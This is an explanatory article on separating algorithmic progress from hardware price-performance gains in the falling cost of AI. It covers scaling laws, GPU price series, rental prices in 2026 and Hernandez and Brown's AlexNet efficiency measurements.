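# Algorithmic progress and Moore's Law as sources of cheaper AI: how the two are compared and what the comparison shows

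## What is being compared, and how the two rates combine

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability, such as recognising objects in photographs at a given accuracy, usually gets cheaper after someone first achieves it, because of two long-running trends. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more arithmetic. People often call this Moore's Law, though strictly speaking that law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years. Methods also improve, so the same result takes less arithmetic. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name because it covers every cause other than hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, suggests in its Gradient Updates newsletter that better training data may account for most of this progress.

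Better hardware and better algorithms can together make training much cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold in four years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of four. Dividing 200 by four leaves a factor of at least 50 for better methods, cheaper cloud services and more skilful use of the machines.

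### Training, inference and scaling laws

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist mostly of additions and multiplications, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is usually called "compute". For a language model, researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train.

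A developer pays for training once per model and for inference at every use, so the two costs should be counted separately. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, either by training a small model for much longer than its size would warrant or by training it to imitate a larger one ("distillation"). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. A drop in the price of running a model can therefore come from higher spending on training.

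Holding a capability fixed requires a way to measure it. The most direct measure is loss, which is a number for how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss is high when it gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Another measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as exam questions. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two because loss improves smoothly, whereas the ability to do something useful, like solving a coding problem, can appear abruptly and is harder to predict.

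The smoothness of loss is what makes the whole comparison possible. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *E* is the error that no model could remove, because text is never wholly predictable. The middle term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited data. A larger network can represent finer regularities of language, and a larger dataset provides more evidence of them, so increasing either removes part of the remaining error. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters would shrink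 the middle term to about 79% of its previous value. This kind of formula, called a scaling law, is an empirical fit, but it has held over several orders of magnitude of compute.

A scaling law can also convert an improvement in method into the extra compute that would lower the loss by the same amount. Because each further reduction in loss takes so much compute, a method that lowers the loss slightly can substitute for a large increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, typically lowers the removable part of the loss by 4.6%. Achieving that improvement through scale alone would have taken about 7.2 times as much compute, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This multiple is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. "Effective compute" is the physical compute a developer uses multiplied by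 the gain over some older method, which gives the amount the older method would have needed for the same result.

### The cost identity

Pilz and colleagues set out the accounting as a chain of two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Fix the performance and read the chain backwards, and the cost is

$$\text{cost} = \text{operations needed} \times \text{price per operation}$$

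If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of *a* and the price per operation falls by a factor of *h*, the cost falls by a factor of *a* × *h*. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the same point in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* about their image-recognition data, where algorithms gave a 44-fold gain and Moore's Law gave an 11-fold gain.

Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> of them, so the run costs $1 million. Suppose also that the operations needed fall 3× a year and compute gets 1.3× cheaper a year, the two rates that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes from the literature. The same result then costs $1 million ÷ (3 × 1.3), or about $256,000, after one year and about $17,000 after three years.

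How much of the first year's saving is algorithmic? Dollars give no single answer. Apply the algorithmic gain first and it saves $667,000, which is 90% of the total; apply it after the hardware gain and it saves $513,000, or 69%. Logarithms remove the ambiguity, because they turn the product into a sum:

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.3} = \frac{1.099}{1.361} \approx 81\%$$

The algorithmic share is 81% whichever gain is taken first. Epoch AI uses the same rule to split the growth of training compute among its causes. For example, use of the chips' capacity grew about 1.1× a year in the few models with data, and would have made up 7% of that growth.

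Some authors give a yearly factor and others a halving time. At a yearly factor *f*, the halving time in months is

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln f}$$

and, going the other way, *f* = 2<sup>12/T</sup>. Small differences in the yearly factor compound quickly:

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 32 months | 3.7× |
| 1.41× | 24 months | 5.7× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 243× |
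| 3.9× | 6.1 months | 902× |

The 1.41× row corresponds to doubling every two years, the usual reading of Moore's Law. The reciprocals of the halving times add, so 7.6 months for algorithms and 32 months for hardware combine to 6.1 months, which matches the last row.

Rates expressed in the same unit can still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post about large language models that was revised in February 2026, compares three published figures with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. It argues that the figures describe quite different things, despite their apparent near-perfect agreement. The 8-month figure is for the compute needed for training. The 7½-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which takes the yearly fall in the prices customers pay to run models with public parameters and divides it by the fall in hardware prices, leaving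 about 3× a year. This is a legitimate use of the cost identity, but it applies to inference, so the match with a training figure could be a coincidence.

The identity also requires algorithmic progress to be measured as a reduction in the compute needed for the same result. Researchers sometimes measure the improvement in results for the same compute instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does both, and its second method gives a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own capability scale. That gain can't be multiplied by a hardware price until a scaling law converts it into a compute reduction, which adds any error in the scaling law to the estimate.

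### Cheaper compute, less compute, more money

Higher spending is easy to confuse with algorithmic progress or Moore's Law, because developers have trained more capable models partly by paying for much bigger training runs. A bigger budget raises the best capability available, but it doesn't make any given level of capability cheaper.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5× a year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2× a year, close to the reported growth in compute, though the periods differ and the close match is probably partly coincidence. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the logarithmic growth in training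 compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending and some to hardware. Spending has continued to grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The most expensive training runs keep getting more expensive, even though the cost of achieving any fixed result keeps falling. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive runs has grown by 2.4× a year since 2016. Chips have also become more expensive while the compute they provide has become cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI puts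 its performance at about 200 times the P100's, which makes it about 37 times better per dollar.

The confusion can reverse a conclusion. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 algorithmic progress in language models was worth about 22,000 times more compute, while the physical compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. In logarithms, physical compute contributed 58% of the combined growth. That looks like a win for hardware over algorithms, and it isn't one, because the million-fold growth is hardware and money together. A two-year doubling in operations per dollar gives a factor of about 23 over nine years, which leaves some 44,000-fold for bigger budgets. Take the budgets out, and algorithms account for about 76% of the fall in the cost of a fixed result. (The 22,000 is itself shaky. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and saw no gain of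 even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.)

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year, rounded down from the product of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Its estimate for the cost of running a fixed workload omits the investment factor, so the cost falls by 1.5 × 3, or at least 4× a year.

This accounting does not show what caused what. Hernandez and Brown thought rising investment had probably helped to sustain algorithmic progress. Some methods also help only in large training runs, so without that investment their gains would hardly have shown up in the record.

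### What a comparison has to state

Whether algorithms are found to have improved faster than hardware can depend on which test is used, what score is required, and whether savings are measured in computing operations or dollars. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image network, had fallen tenfold. Entrants to DawnBench, a public contest with the same accuracy target, cut the dollar cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, competition between cloud providers and better use of the hardware, so attributing the whole reduction to algorithms would greatly overstate their contribution.

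The choice of hardware series changes the algorithmic share even when the algorithmic estimate stays the same. Replacing the 1.3× in the invented example with the 1.49× on Epoch AI's dashboard lowers that share from 81% to 73%. For inference, operations per second may not be the right measure, because memory and the links between chips also limit how fast a model runs. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year on an index that includes these limits, compared with 2.6× for raw computing capacity.

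An algorithmic gain is always measured against an older method, and its size can depend on how much compute both methods get. Multiplying compute by a single number for algorithmic gains to get effective compute assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, but it may well be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that for runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, tiny by present standards, the whole algorithmic gain could be as little as 20×, which is less than the hardware gain over the same years. A claim about algorithmic progress therefore needs to include both the reference algorithm and the amount of compute.

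The last choice is the time window. Epoch AI's 1.49× a year is an average of uneven growth. Chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a comparison ending in mid-2024, algorithms would have appeared to account for nearly all the progress.

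## Choosing and measuring the hardware trend

Gordon Moore's two famous forecasts were about the number of components on a chip, not speed or operations per dollar. In 1965 Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that each generation of chips has a number of components that minimizes the cost per component. With too few components on a chip, the packaging makes each one expensive, and with too many, defects spoil too many chips. That number had roughly doubled each year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

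The 1975 forecast, now called Moore's Law, gives a rate for the cost of AI only with further assumptions. In 2022, for example, Epoch AI compared the law with the record of graphics chips. It took the law to mean that operations per second double every two years, and noted that the two quantities are not quite comparable.

### Transistors, speed, price and energy

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games but suit neural networks because they do many multiplications at once. Nvidia, the dominant maker, launched its P100 in 2016 and its H100 in 2022. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 5.2 times as many transistors as the P100, which is a doubling every two and a half years. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 47 times as high. It uses 700 watts, up from 300, so it does 20 times as many operations per joule. It can read its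 memory only 4.6 times as fast.

Speed grew faster than transistor count mainly because Nvidia devoted more of the transistors to matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks need most. An ordinary arithmetic unit on a GPU does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The tensor core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers) and does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. Energy per operation fell more slowly than speed rose. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also needed proportionally less power, so chips could get much faster without using more electricity. Since that stopped, faster chips have generally used more.

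Faster chips have also become more expensive. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 Nvidia chips and fitted exponential trends. For the fastest chip of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew 69% a year and launch price grew 23% a year. Dividing one by the other gives about 37% a year for speed per dollar. Speed per watt grew 55% a year. (For leading AI chips from all makers, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the lower figure in its title.)

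Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from memory, improved by only 5.6% a year per dollar in the same data. Inference depends heavily on this rate. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the chip must read every parameter for every token and does only about one operation per byte read, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves them all, but memory remains a limit. Applying a speed-per-dollar trend to inference may therefore greatly overestimate the savings from better hardware.

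### Building a price-performance series

The measured rate of improvement in price-performance depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI's 2022 study merged two databases into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It left out older GPUs because programmers could not yet use them for general computing. Across all 470, operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that appear in machine-learning papers, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the machine-learning rate was faster partly because laboratories bought better chips as their budgets grew, which would make hardware progress look faster than it was.

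The newest series, from Epoch AI, takes the opposite approach and lets the mix of chips people buy affect the measurement. It adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 models, and divides the total by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar varies widely between chips within a quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price, and a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. The Google figure overstates the chip's advantage, though, because Google designs the chip and pays a manufacturer to make it. Epoch AI therefore uses the procurement cost, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

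Most of these chips have no official price. Epoch AI uses reported transactions, remarks by executives and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid for Nvidia's chips. It usually applies one price to a chip's entire sales run, so a series of this kind misses most discounts and surcharges after launch. The H100 is an exception, with estimated prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

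The analyst must also decide which costs to include besides the GPU itself. A GPU needs a server to run in, and training needs fast links between servers. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the cost per GPU includes the server's processors, casing and internal links. Our World in Data's widely read chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only the purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

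Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. An H100 running all year at 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $610 at ten cents each. The chip's 2023 price, spread over four years, comes to $7,500 a year. Cooling and the rest of the server add to the electricity bill, but even a large change in power prices would change the total cost per operation only slightly. A power shortage raises costs in another way, by limiting how many chips can run.

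Adjusting for inflation has a modest effect over short periods. Epoch AI's newest series rises 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% a year without the adjustment. Sources differ on which price index to use. Epoch AI and Our World in Data use consumer prices, which show what a buyer gives up in ordinary goods, while Rahman uses a producer price index for the data industry.

Number format has a much larger effect. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise but lets a chip multiply them faster. In a 2019 estimate that Epoch AI reviewed, price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years in a fused form of 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.8-year figure is weak evidence because it was based on only nine chips. With 91 chips, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the two formats, though the confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years for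 16-bit chips did not rule one out.

Whether 16-bit speed should include gains from tensor cores is debatable. Epoch AI finds growth of 36% a year in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and treats tensor cores as an additional gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two in a single trend, switching to tensor-core speeds once these exist, and find growth of 62% a year over all 102 chips. Their choice better describes what AI developers experienced, because neural networks run on tensor cores. But it is riskier for forecasting, because built-in 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores together raised speeds about tenfold from 2016 onwards, and a chip maker can introduce them only once.

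All of these series use peak speed, the figure on the specification sheet. Researchers use it because it is available for every chip and comparable across decades, but no real program reaches it. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43% of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on thousands of H100s in 2024. If that percentage stayed constant, a peak-speed series would still give the right trend. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so the percentage tends to fall unless programmers find ways to keep the chips busy.

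### The main estimates

Grace (2017), for the research group AI Impacts, found that computing was taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, compared with about four years over the previous couple of decades. She used theoretical GPU speeds from Wikipedia and a collection of processor benchmark results, and described the data as a mess in which resolving one error mostly led to several more. Epoch AI's 2022 study covered far more chips and found faster progress. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, which would rule out Grace's rate. Its 2023 follow-up gave doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

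The table converts each estimate to a yearly factor.

| Series | Hardware and period | Measure | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2017 | GPUs and other processors, the years before 2017 | Theoretical speed or benchmark score per dollar | about 1.2× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak speed per dollar | 1.33× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning GPUs, up to 2023 | Peak speed per dollar | 1.39× |
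| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs, up to 2024 | Peak speed per dollar, server included | about 1.3× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Fastest Nvidia chip each year, 2007–2025 | 16-bit peak speed per dollar, no inflation adjustment | 1.37× |
| Epoch AI, newest | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.49× |

Apart from Grace's, the long series agree fairly well, at 1.3× to 1.4× a year. That agreement is partly a coincidence, since Del Sozzo and colleagues combine much faster rises in both speed and price. The newest series shows faster growth, but it is weak evidence of an acceleration because it covers only twelve quarters and its 90% confidence interval, 1.36× to 1.66×, overlaps the long-run rates. Nearly all its growth came with the switch to Blackwell chips, so the average depends heavily on the period including exactly one change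 of chip generation.

### Prices in 2026

The newest series stops at the end of 2025, just as rents for the H100 began to rise. Most users of AI chips rent them by the hour, and until late 2025 most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as better chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys over 100 buyers and sellers each month, puts the low for a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 the price had risen 38% to $2.35. A trend of 1.3× a year would have made computing about 10% cheaper over those five months.

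Rents continued to climb. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, while Nvidia's newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Renters could not avoid the increase by switching to the B200. It has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so in August it cost roughly $2.40 to $2.55 to do the work an H100 does in an hour. In January, that work cost just under $2 on an H100, which was then the cheaper option.

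Other trackers show much larger rises. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The firm's data came from Ornn, a company that arranges chip rentals. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* notes that Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund led an investment round in Ornn in June. Rents have clearly risen, but the size of the B200 increase is uncertain.

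Some of the disagreement comes from mixing different kinds of price. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53, 29% above the transaction price. Providers also change advertised rates rarely and in jumps. For example, Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. A series that started with contract prices and ended with advertised ones would show a steep rise even in a flat market.

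Purchase prices rose too, largely because of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* says contract prices for ordinary memory jumped 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and that analysts projected another 58 to 63% in the second, which would roughly triple the price in six months. SemiAnalysis found that server builders raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen, and that some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which tightened the rental market further. Data-centre space and gas turbines also became much more expensive. In August, The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* reported that Nvidia-based servers shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more in many cases.

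The same report puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so buyers pay about four times what a product costs to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, prices would halve, and every price-performance series that uses Nvidia's prices would show performance per dollar doubling with no change in the technology.

Rents then fell late in the year. *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, reports that Ornn's hourly rate for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. It also cites an executive who said that some multi-year contracts had become 30 to 40% cheaper within weeks. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price to smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. These are large cuts, but from a very high level. If Ornn's B200 rate had held its 120% gain until November, an 8.8% fall would still leave it at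 twice the January rate.

Both renting and buying chips became more expensive over 2026 as a whole, and the available evidence suggests that renters had not recovered their losses by December. Prices rose because demand outgrew supply, not because chips got worse, even though Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

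### Where hardware ends and software begins

Some gains, such as those from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, need new chips and new software together. The chip must have circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and the training program must keep very small numbers from rounding to zero, usually by scaling them up and keeping a more precise copy of the parameters. Neither part saves anything without the other, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between hardware and software.

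The answer can still depend on whether the analyst credits a gain to hardware or to algorithms. Suppose a developer moves a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on a chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits, and gets an equally good model for half the money. A study of algorithmic progress that counts operations would show no gain, because the number of operations is the same. Epoch AI's newest hardware series would show none either, because it multiplies operations per second by their width in bits, and doubling the speed while halving the width leaves the total unchanged. *The Price of Progress*, which divides falling inference prices by Rahman's rate for a fixed number format, would attribute the whole saving to algorithms, while a hardware series that always used the fastest available format would attribute it to hardware.

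Any of these conventions can work if the analyst applies the same one to both hardware and algorithmic progress. Counting operations and treating the number format as part of the hardware is probably the easiest, because most studies of algorithmic progress already count operations without regard to their precision. The hardware series must then follow the formats developers used at each date, rather than switch to a new format as soon as a chip supports it.

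Sparsity raises the same problem. Nvidia's chips since 2020 can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the peak speed on the specification sheet. Developers benefit only if they can train a network to fit that pattern without losing accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave sparsity out of their main trends for the fastest chips, and a cost comparison should do the same unless the models being compared use it.

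Nvidia's own figures show how much these choices matter. In 2023 Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, divided a thousandfold rise in the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU over ten years into four factors:

- simpler number formats, 16×
- more complex instructions, such as those for tensor cores, 12.5×
- smaller transistors and other improvements in manufacturing, 2.5×
- sparsity, 2×

This is a vendor's account of peak speed, and it leaves out price and power. Even so, it attributes only 13% of the gain, measured in logarithms, to manufacturing. Without the contributions of number formats and sparsity, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 31-fold over ten years, almost exactly a doubling every two years. Nvidia's faster trend is popularly called Huang's Law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues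 object that such figures mix formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They also doubt that this rate can continue. The second objection is strong, since a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values and leaves little room for further cuts in precision.

Faster kernels are closer to pure software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In 2024, FlashAttention-3 presented a faster kernel for the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. It reported reaching 75% of the H100's peak speed, up from 35% for the previous version on the same chip and with the same mathematics. But the new kernel relied on features that the H100's predecessors lacked, so it would have been of little use on older machines.

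Gains like these are easier to handle as a separate term. With *u* as utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a program achieves, the cost of a training run on rented chips is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times u} \times \text{hourly rent}$$

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.19 million at October 2025 contract prices and $1.65 million at March 2026 prices. Raising utilization to 50% lowers the March cost to $1.32 million, which offsets most of the increase. A comparison that used peak speed and 2024 purchase prices would not reflect either change.

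### Matching the series to the question

Over seven years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 11, doubling every 2.5 years gives 7, and growth of 1.3× a year gives 6.3. Epoch AI's rate of 1.49× a year, if it lasted that long, would give 16.

If the cost of some fixed capability fell 500-fold in those seven years, a two-year doubling in hardware would leave a factor of 44 for everything else, while hardware growth of 1.3× a year would leave 80 and 1.49× would leave 31. The choice of hardware trend alone therefore changes the estimate of algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The two-year doubling is the least defensible of the three because it describes transistors rather than prices. Hernandez and Brown used it to calculate the 11-fold hardware gain they compared with their image-recognition result, and a measured price series would have made the algorithmic share larger.

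Rahman's 1.3× is a reasonable default for hardware's long-run contribution to cheaper training, because it includes the server and holds the number format fixed. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is better for measuring what the industry got for its money in a particular year. A start-up could not have predicted its 2026 bill from either one. Only contract rents would show that, and the start-up would need to compare them per unit of work across several chips, since the cheapest option can change within months.

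Inference calls for a measure that includes memory. The choice of measure matters most when a single user is waiting for a reply. In that case, the relevant trend for Nvidia's fastest chips is closer to the 5.6% a year for memory bandwidth per dollar than to the 37% for arithmetic. Over seven years, these rates compound to factors of 1.5 and 9. Operations per joule suit a data centre that can't get more electricity, because the best chip there is the one that does the most work per watt, almost regardless of its price.

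## Measuring how much less compute an old result now needs

Hardware trends give the price of an operation, but the comparison also requires the number of operations needed to reach a fixed result. The most direct way to measure that number is to train newer models until they match an old result and count the operations used. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition.

### The AlexNet experiment

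The old result was AlexNet's accuracy at sorting ImageNet photographs into categories. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Their target was the 79.1% reached by a public re-implementation of AlexNet.

They compared AlexNet with 15 newer networks, mostly using example code from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and keeping its suggested settings. A full run lasted 90 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. They noted the epoch at which each network first matched AlexNet and ignored all computing after that point. The count is then

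$$\text{operations} = \text{operations per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs to reach the target}$$

AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations per image and needed 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, takes 0.39 billion and needed 4, according to figures its designers supplied. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} = \frac{69.3}{1.56} \approx 44$$

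Most of the 44-fold saving came from needing 22 times fewer epochs, and the rest from halving the work per image. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, did 2.6 times as much work per image as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer epochs, for a net saving of 4.3 times. ShuffleNet, the most efficient network up to 2018, needed 4.5 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times less work per image, for a total saving of 25 times. Newer networks were not always more efficient. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but used about 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same 79.1% accuracy.

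Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, or about 1.7× a year. (The endpoints alone, 44× in seven years, give slightly over 15 months.)

The measured gain depended surprisingly heavily on the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate during a run. Under a schedule that lowered it in sudden steps, many of the newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after a tenfold cut. Hernandez and Brown switched every network they trained except AlexNet to a smooth decline, which often raised the measured gain by two to four times with no meaningful change in final accuracy. At one doubling every two years, Moore's Law would take two to four years to produce the same increase.

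### Why 44× and 11× multiply

Hernandez and Brown compare their 44× with an 11× figure that assumes a doubling every two years. OpenAI, where both then worked, said in its summary that the doubling referred to operations per dollar and that the actual trend had recently slowed.

The 44× is a reduction in the number of operations, so it does not include the 11× gain from hardware. Training AlexNet takes the same number of operations on a 2019 chip as on a 2012 chip, but the newer chip does them faster and more cheaply. People sometimes treat the 11× as part of the 44× and wrongly conclude that algorithms contributed only 4×. The two gains should be multiplied, so if the 11× holds, the same result became about 44 × 11, or 480 times, cheaper.

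If training AlexNet cost $1,000 in 2012, the old method would cost about $91 on 2019 hardware, the new method about $23 on 2012 hardware, and the new method about $2 on 2019 hardware. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the fall in cost. If hardware improved by 1.3× a year instead, the combined gain would be about 280× and the algorithmic share 67%. Dividing out the hardware gain is correct only for a figure in dollars, such as DawnBench's 184×, because such a figure already includes the effect of cheaper chips.

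Hernandez and Brown also multiplied ShuffleNet's 25× by the 300,000-fold growth in the physical compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper. It relies on the big assumption that a gain measured on an old image-classification task applies to the largest experiments of 2018. The 300,000-fold growth also reflects much larger budgets as well as better hardware, so the estimate can't be used to compare algorithms with hardware.

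### Other tasks, and inference

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for several other results:

| Cost measured | Old result | Newer method | Reduction in operations | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | EfficientNet-b1 | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| Training | English–French translation, Seq2Seq level | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
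| Training | English–French translation, GNMT level | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Training | Go, AlphaGo Zero level | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Training | Dota 2, OpenAI Five level | OpenAI Five rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |
| Inference | ImageNet, AlexNet level | ShuffleNet | 18× | 5 years | 15 months |
| Inference | ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | EfficientNet-b0 | 10× | 3.5 years | 13 months |

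The translation and game figures come from published or estimated totals, not from retraining under matched conditions. For example, training the Seq2Seq translation system took an estimated 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations reached the same quality about 20% of the way through, after 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which is 61 times fewer than Seq2Seq used.

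The two game results are the weakest evidence of algorithmic progress. In each, one laboratory was refining its own recent system, so the rates reflect early improvements to that system more than progress across the field. Dota 2's makers also released balance changes about every two weeks during the original ten months of training. The rerun trained only on the final version, so part of the 5× saving came from not having to adapt to those changes.

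The inference rates are close to the training rates on the same photographs. This is mildly reassuring, but there are only two inference rates, and both measure operations per image, not the price a customer pays.

### Objections to the 44×

The headline figure comes from one task, so it may not hold for others. But Hernandez and Brown say that translation improved even faster, and that the techniques behind the gain are not specific to photographs. One of these techniques, batch normalization, keeps the numbers passing between a network's layers in a steady range. In an earlier experiment, it reduced the operations needed to match the Inception network by a factor of 14.

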